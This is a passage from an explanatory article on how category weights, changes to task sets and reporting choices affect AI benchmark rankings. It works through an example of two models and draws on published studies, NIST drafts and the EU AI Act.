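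The models had not changed, so the faster trend came mainly from the new tasks and partly from having fewer models in the comparison. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It concluded that evaluators should define the range of tasks they want to measure, which would let them draw new tasks from the same range as the old ones.

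METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, so it checked separately how much of the difference in results came from the software. It ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software, and two did significantly better with the old. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same results with either.

The new set soon became too easy. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published another update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that this update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

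The company can avoid some of these difficulties by running its current models on both versions whenever it changes the test. Suppose it adds contract editing with 5 percent of the weight and reduces the other weights in proportion. If Model A gets half the contract questions right, its score falls from 72 to 70.9, and the company should compare the next model's score with 70.9. It can't subtract 1.1 points from every old score, because a model that is good at contracts would gain from the change. If Model B gets 90 percent of the contract questions right, its score rises from 84.25 to 84.5.

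Questions based on incidents need low weights in the main score. The assistant's fault with unusual blood test units affects 1 request in 10,000. If the company added 20 questions about it to the old test and Model A failed them all, its pooled score would fall from 82.5 to 80.9, although the fault lowers real accuracy by 0.01 points. The company should put these questions in the stress set and, after fixing the fault, write new versions to check that the fix works beyond the original example.

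If the company drops only the questions that every model now answers correctly, the remaining test becomes harder and all the scores fall. The company can instead replace a random fifth of the questions each year. This keeps the rest representative of the original test and lets the company compare models from successive years on the questions that both years share.

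## Testing whether a conclusion survives other weights, and what to report

Even a well-proportioned test relies on weights that others might reasonably set differently. The company's traffic shares come from past logs, and next year's users may ask more about code. Before choosing Model B, the company should work out how much the weights would have to change for Model A to win, which requires only the category scores it already has.

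### Where the order reverses

If one model is better in every category, it has the higher average under any weights. Otherwise, write *w* for a category's weight and *g* for Model A's accuracy in it minus Model B's. Summing over the categories:

A's lead = Σ *w* × *g*

The order reverses where this sum crosses zero. In the company's test, *g* is 10 for coding, 5 for mathematics, −15 for writing and −30 for medical advice. Many combinations of four weights give zero, but the company can simplify the question by grouping coding with mathematics, where A leads, and writing with medical advice, where B leads. If it keeps the traffic proportions within each pair, the only number left to vary is the total weight on the first pair.

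A's average lead in coding and mathematics = (0.15 × 10 + 0.10 × 5) / 0.25 = 8 points

B's average lead in writing and medical advice = (0.55 × 15 + 0.20 × 30) / 0.75 = 19 points

If coding and mathematics together have a weight of *x*, the models tie when 8 × *x* = 19 × (1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 19/27, or about 70 percent. Model A scores higher only when the weight is above that. Coding and mathematics make up 25 percent of the company's traffic, so its logs would have to be badly wrong to change the choice. For the software firm, the two subjects make up 87 percent of requests, so Model A is better.

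The threshold is an estimate, because each category score comes from a limited number of questions. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the results are compatible with a threshold from about 55 to 83 percent. The company's 25 percent is far below that range, but the old test's 80 percent is inside it. Even with the test's own weights, therefore, Model A's lead on the pooled average was never clear, since it was 2.75 points with a margin of error of about 3.4 points.

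### Leaving out a category and varying the weights

Another check is to leave out one category at a time, scale the remaining weights to add up to one, and recalculate the lead.

| Category left out | Traffic weights | Equal weights | Pooled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B by 12.3 | B by 7.5 | A by 2.8 |
| Coding | B by 16.2 | B by 13.3 | B by 4.5 |
| Mathematics | B by 14.2 | B by 11.7 | A by 1.8 |
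| Writing | B by 8.9 | B by 5.0 | A by 5.9 |
| Medical advice | B by 7.8 | Tie | A by 4.5 |

With traffic weights, B wins every time. A's lead on the pooled score depends on coding. B's lead on the equal-category average comes entirely from medical advice, which has only 50 questions.

A less drastic test than dropping a category is to assume that each traffic share could be wrong by up to half, so that coding could be anywhere from 7.5 to 22.5 percent. To find the best case for Model A, the company gives every category its lowest allowed weight, then distributes the remaining weight by raising each category to its limit in turn, starting with those where A does best. This gives 22.5 percent to coding, 15 to mathematics, 52.5 to writing and 10 to medical advice, and B still leads by 7.9 points. Filling the categories in the opposite order gives the best case for B, a lead of 16.6 points.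 With the same leeway around the old test's shares, the result ranges from a lead of 6.4 points for A to a lead of 0.9 for B.

Sometimes people disagree over a few specific sets of weights, perhaps from different departments. If B wins under each set, it also wins under every blend of them, because its lead is a weighted sum. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* estimates how many questions are needed to check several sets at once, by repeatedly sampling existing results for the two best models on MMLU. It took a median of about 200 questions to show that the leader was ahead under one set of weights, and about 285 to show it for three sets and therefore for all their blends. The 285 figure relies on a sampling plan tuned to the full results, which a real evaluator would not have.

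With many models, an evaluator can try thousands of weightings and record each model's best and worst rank. *HandWorldBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 11 models that generate videos of hands handling objects. The benchmark has 500 cases and 17 measures in six equally weighted categories. The paper tried 88,913 combinations, with each category's weight between one twelfth and one quarter. It also found the largest and smallest possible gap between each pair of models. Each occurs at one of only 20 extreme weightings, in which three categories have a weight of one quarter and the other three one twelfth.

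The overall leader, JointControlVideo, stayed first throughout, leading the runner-up by 0.5 to 6.1 points. Of the 55 pairs of models, 47 never changed order, and no model moved more than three places.

The winner could change within two of the benchmark's three subsets, which cover human hands, simulated robot hands and real robot hands. For simulated hands, the model Wan2.1 led by 1.8 points. But one measure, which checks whether objects look the same when they come back into view, applied to only three of the 108 cases and still determined a twelfth of the total score. Without that measure, Wan2.1 fell to fourth.

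Sampling error adds to the uncertainty about weights. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 200 cases, JointControlVideo's smallest lead under any allowed weighting was about 1 point, with a 95 percent interval from −0.2 to 2.3. It stays first under every allowed weighting, but the least favorable weights combined with a different sample of cases could still move it out of first place.

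### The argument that weights matter little

An old argument from psychology suggests that most of this effort is unnecessary. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argued that when several measures point in the same direction, equal weights predict an outcome almost as well as the best possible weights. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, collected cases in which equally weighted scores predicted better than expert judges did. Equal weights could also match weights fitted to data, since fitted weights pick up the noise in a small sample. Choosing the right measures and putting them on a common scale mattered more than the exact weights.

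The reason is that correlated categories leave the weights little to change. Suppose there are *k* categories with the same spread of scores across models, and any two categories have a correlation of *r*. If the spread is 1, the variance of a weighted average is *r* + (1 − *r*) × Σ*w*². Its covariance with the equal-category average is *r* + (1 − *r*) / *k*, which is also the variance of the equal-category average. The correlation between the two averages is therefore:

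√{[*r* + (1 − *r*) / *k*] / [*r* + (1 − *r*) × Σ*w*²]}

For the company's traffic weights, Σ*w*² is 0.375. The last column below assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between categories | Correlation between equal and traffic-weighted averages | Pairs of models that change order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 4% |

Language models' abilities tend to rise together. In the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, Sharma and colleagues found that one general factor explained most of the pattern in the answers. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which used simulated conversations to test whether ten models helped or harmed users' wellbeing. They drew on 26 smaller benchmarks, on subjects from legal help to emotional dependence. Ranking the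 models by how often they did helpful things gave almost the same order as ranking them by how often they avoided harmful ones, with a correlation of 0.94. For individual benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73 for helpful behavior and 0.80 for avoiding harm. A benchmark on financial advice was an exception, with a correlation of −0.57.

The psychologists' argument only partly applies to the company. Wainer and Dawes were looking for weights that would predict some other outcome, such as a student's later grades. The company wants to know what share of its users' requests will go well. That share depends by definition on how much of the traffic each category receives, so using equal weights would measure something else.

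High correlations across many models are also weak evidence of how two close competitors compare, because close competitors usually have similar general ability and differ mainly in their particular strengths.

### The argument that the mix is a hidden variable

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* argues the opposite, calling the composition of a benchmark a "hidden variable" in comparisons between models. Its database, BenchHub, contains about 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks in ten languages. Evaluators can use its subject and skill labels to assemble a test with whatever mix they want. On a validation set, the subject labels were 87 percent accurate and the skill labels 97 percent. Benchmark names were a poor guide to content, since 65 percent of the English questions were on subjects their benchmark was not advertised as covering.

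The researchers tested 15 models on 32,954 of the English questions. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 (29.5 percent) ranked in a different order on science questions than on questions about art and sports. The median model ranked five places higher in its best subject than in its worst.

They also compared the four ways of drawing 1,000-question tests, using 100 tests for each. They compared each model's ranks under every pair of methods and found a statistically significant difference in 53.3 percent of these comparisons. With 100 tests per method, even a slight shift in a model's typical rank can be statistically significant, so this figure does not mean that half of the rankings reversed.

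The effect on an actual choice of model is easier to interpret. For a legal chatbot, the researchers selected questions that combined legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form answers. On these questions, Qwen3-30B replaced the larger Qwen3-Next-80B in first place, and the model ranked third on a generic test dropped out of the top five. For a guide to traditional Korean art, the same model came first on both tests, but different models took third and fifth place.

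These reversals are compatible with a strong general factor. Under the bell-curve assumption, a reversal rate of 29.5 percent of model pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between the two sets of scores, so models that are good at science tend to be good at art and sports too. Moving all the weight from one subject to another is the most extreme reweighting possible, and chance probably explains some of the reversals between models with nearly equal scores.

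### Why some rankings hold

Several recent studies tried other weights and found that the ranking barely changed. The category scores usually explain why. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* ranked 15 models on MMLU under three weightings and got the same order each time. The leader beat the runner-up in all 57 subjects, by between 0.3 and 31.6 points, so no weighting could reverse those two. For the other models, the unchanged order is weaker evidence that the ranking would survive other weights, because the paper deliberately used weightings that were close to one another.

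*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) tested seven models on running a simulated online clothing shop. The score gives 70 percent to financial results, 20 percent to reliability in shipping orders and handling returns, and 10 percent to keeping the shop attended. Doubling the weight on reliability or counting only financial results barely changed the ranking.

All seven models got full marks for attendance, so it could not affect their order. The models rank in the same order on finances and reliability, except that Gemini 3.8 Flash is 4.2 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on finances and 8 points behind it on reliability. If attendance keeps its 10 percent weight, GPT moves ahead of Gemini overall once reliability has more than about 31 percent of the total weight.

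The weights on the shop's 11 scenarios matter more. Claude Opus 4.8 ranks second overall, behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but beats it in four scenarios that involve supply shocks or a collapse in demand. It leads by an average of 6.5 points in those four and trails by an average of 8.9 in the other seven. Opus would rank first if those four scenarios carried more than about 58 percent of the weight, up from 36 percent now. That weighting might be reasonable for a shop in an unstable market.

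Evaluators can mistake a ranking that holds across repeated runs for one that holds under other weights. In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) ran nine models three times on each of 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do. The models ranked in the same order each time, so random variation in their work did not affect the ranking. But every run used the same weights, so the repeats did not test whether other weights would change the order. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, while Claude Opus 4.6 did better on presentation and on risk and compliance, so a bank that cared mainly about those two might prefer Claude.

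The results for individual tasks suggest which of the other rankings are secure. GPT-5.2 beat Grok 4 on 98 percent of the tasks, so almost any mix of tasks would keep them in that order. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on only 54 percent, so a modest change in the mix might reverse their order.

On ImpactBench, GPT-5.6 Terra ranks first at avoiding harm whether every conversation or every benchmark counts equally. GPT-5.6 Luna ranks second when conversations count equally, but falls to fourth, behind Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6, when benchmarks do. Two of the benchmarks contain more than half of the 349 measures of avoiding harm. Weighting benchmarks equally isn't neutral either, because each of the two benchmarks with only one harm measure then counts as much as a benchmark with 109.

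On helpful behavior, all ten models rank in the same order under both weightings. But Terra leads Luna by only 0.2 points, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that leaving out either of the two large benchmarks put Luna ahead.

### Variety makes rankings less stable

A benchmark can have a stable ranking because its categories all measure the same thing. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compared benchmarks to elections, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. They measured diversity by how much the tasks' rankings of the models differed, and sensitivity by how much the overall ranking moved after changes that should be irrelevant, such as rescaling one task's scores or adding other models. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, the more diverse ones were more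 sensitive.

If the company averages ranks instead of scores in its own test, adding a third model can change the order of the first two. Model A ranks first in coding and mathematics and second in writing and medical advice, while Model B does the reverse, so both have an average rank of 1.5. Suppose Model C is added and scores 85 percent in coding, between A and B, and comes last in everything else. B drops to third in coding and its average rank becomes 1.75, while A's stays at 1.5. A now ranks ahead of B, although neither model's answers have changed. If C had come between them in medical advice instead of coding, B would be ahead.

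Averaging scores avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the scale of each score, as in the Artificial Analysis index. If every task ranked the models in the same order, neither adding a model nor changing a scale would matter, but a buyer would learn nothing new from the extra tasks about which model is better. An evaluator who wants a test to reveal different strengths therefore has to accept an overall ranking that depends more on the weights.

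Category weights matter little to the ranking when models differ widely in general ability or when one is ahead in almost every category, as in many comparisons between an old model and a much newer one. They matter a good deal when the models are close overall but have different strengths, or when the intended use is narrow. In the LMArena study, for example, the model that ranked 19th overall was first in mathematics.

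They may also matter more for safety, because a model's behavior depends on what its developer trained it to do as well as on its ability. In ImpactBench, the models' scores spanned 38.6 points for avoiding harm but only 15.9 for helpful behavior.

A stable ranking doesn't mean the score is right. Even if A had beaten B under every weighting, its accuracy would still be 82.5 percent on the old test and 72 percent on the company's traffic. A buyer who needs at least 80 percent accuracy would make the wrong decision by relying on the old test's figure.

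### What to publish

Many benchmark reports leave out most of this information. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues point out that only 16 percent of the 445 benchmark articles examined in *Measuring what Matters* included any statistical testing. A short report can give readers enough to judge a score and recalculate it for their own use. The company choosing between the two models might publish the following.

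| Item | What the company would report |
|---|---|
| Target use | Requests to a general assistant from adults in Britain, mostly on phones, with each request counted once |
| Questions | 500 on coding, 300 on mathematics, 150 on writing, 50 on medical advice |
| Weights and reason | 15, 10, 55 and 20 percent, from the company's logs |
| Model A by category | 90 ± 2.6, 80 ± 4.5, 70 ± 7.3, 60 ± 13.6 |
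| Model B by category | 80 ± 3.5, 75 ± 4.9, 85 ± 5.7, 90 ± 8.3 |
| Overall result | B ahead by 12.3 ± 6.1 points |
| Range of ranks | B first if every traffic share is within half of its stated value; A first if coding and mathematics exceed about 70 percent |
| Failures not seen | No dangerous answers from B to the 50 medical questions, so its rate could be as high as 5.8 percent |
| Known gaps | No questions on editing contracts; medical questions written like textbook cases |

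The wide intervals for medical advice show where the test is weakest. The line about unseen failures keeps readers from taking zero failures on 50 questions as proof of safety.

The company should choose its main weights before it tests the models. Otherwise it could try several sets and publish the one that favors the model it already prefers. It can still report results under other weights afterward, as long as it says which set it chose first.

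Results for each category let readers apply their own weights. Raghuvanshi and colleagues keep their test scenarios secret to stop models from training on them, but they publish each model's average on every component of the score. Anyone can therefore recalculate the overall score with different weights, but not the pass rates, because the team set the pass marks for the original weights. Evaluators who publish a pass rate should also publish the scores used to calculate it.

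An evaluator should decide in advance which categories need their own claims and group the rest, because reporting on every category can require many more questions. In the MMLU study, a cautious method that kept intervals reliable for all 57 subjects at once needed more than 23,000 questions to show which model was ahead overall. Comparing only the overall scores took a few hundred.

### How this compares with official guidance

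NIST, the US standards agency, has published two voluntary documents on the subject in its AI 800 series. AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, came out in January 2026 as a draft for public comment. It covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. The company's statement of target use, margins of error and list of gaps all fit within that outline. Reporting a range of ranks under other weights goes beyond that outline, since the draft leaves the category weights to evaluators.

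AI 800-3, the February 2026 publication on the difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, shows how statistical models can estimate both and the uncertainty in each. But generalized accuracy is still based on the benchmark's mix of subjects. On the company's old test, a careful interval for Model A's generalized accuracy would be around 82.5 percent, while the figure that matters to the company's users is 72 percent, so the company also needs to reweight the categories.

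The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its rule on test data covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to hire workers or triage emergency patients. Article 10 requires the training, validation and testing data for these systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the intended purpose. The data must also suit the people and setting the system is intended for.

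The article sets no number for "sufficiently" and does not require question counts to match traffic. A test with extra questions on a dangerous category could presumably comply if the provider explained the choice and reweighted the results. A provider that published the items in the company's table would have much of the evidence that it complies, but it would also have to show that the test covers the groups of people the system affects.

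The Act originally required these obligations to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The company's general assistant would probably fall outside the rule either way. If the company adapted it to sort emergency patients, the rule would apply, and a test with 50 textbook medical questions would be very hard to defend as representative.
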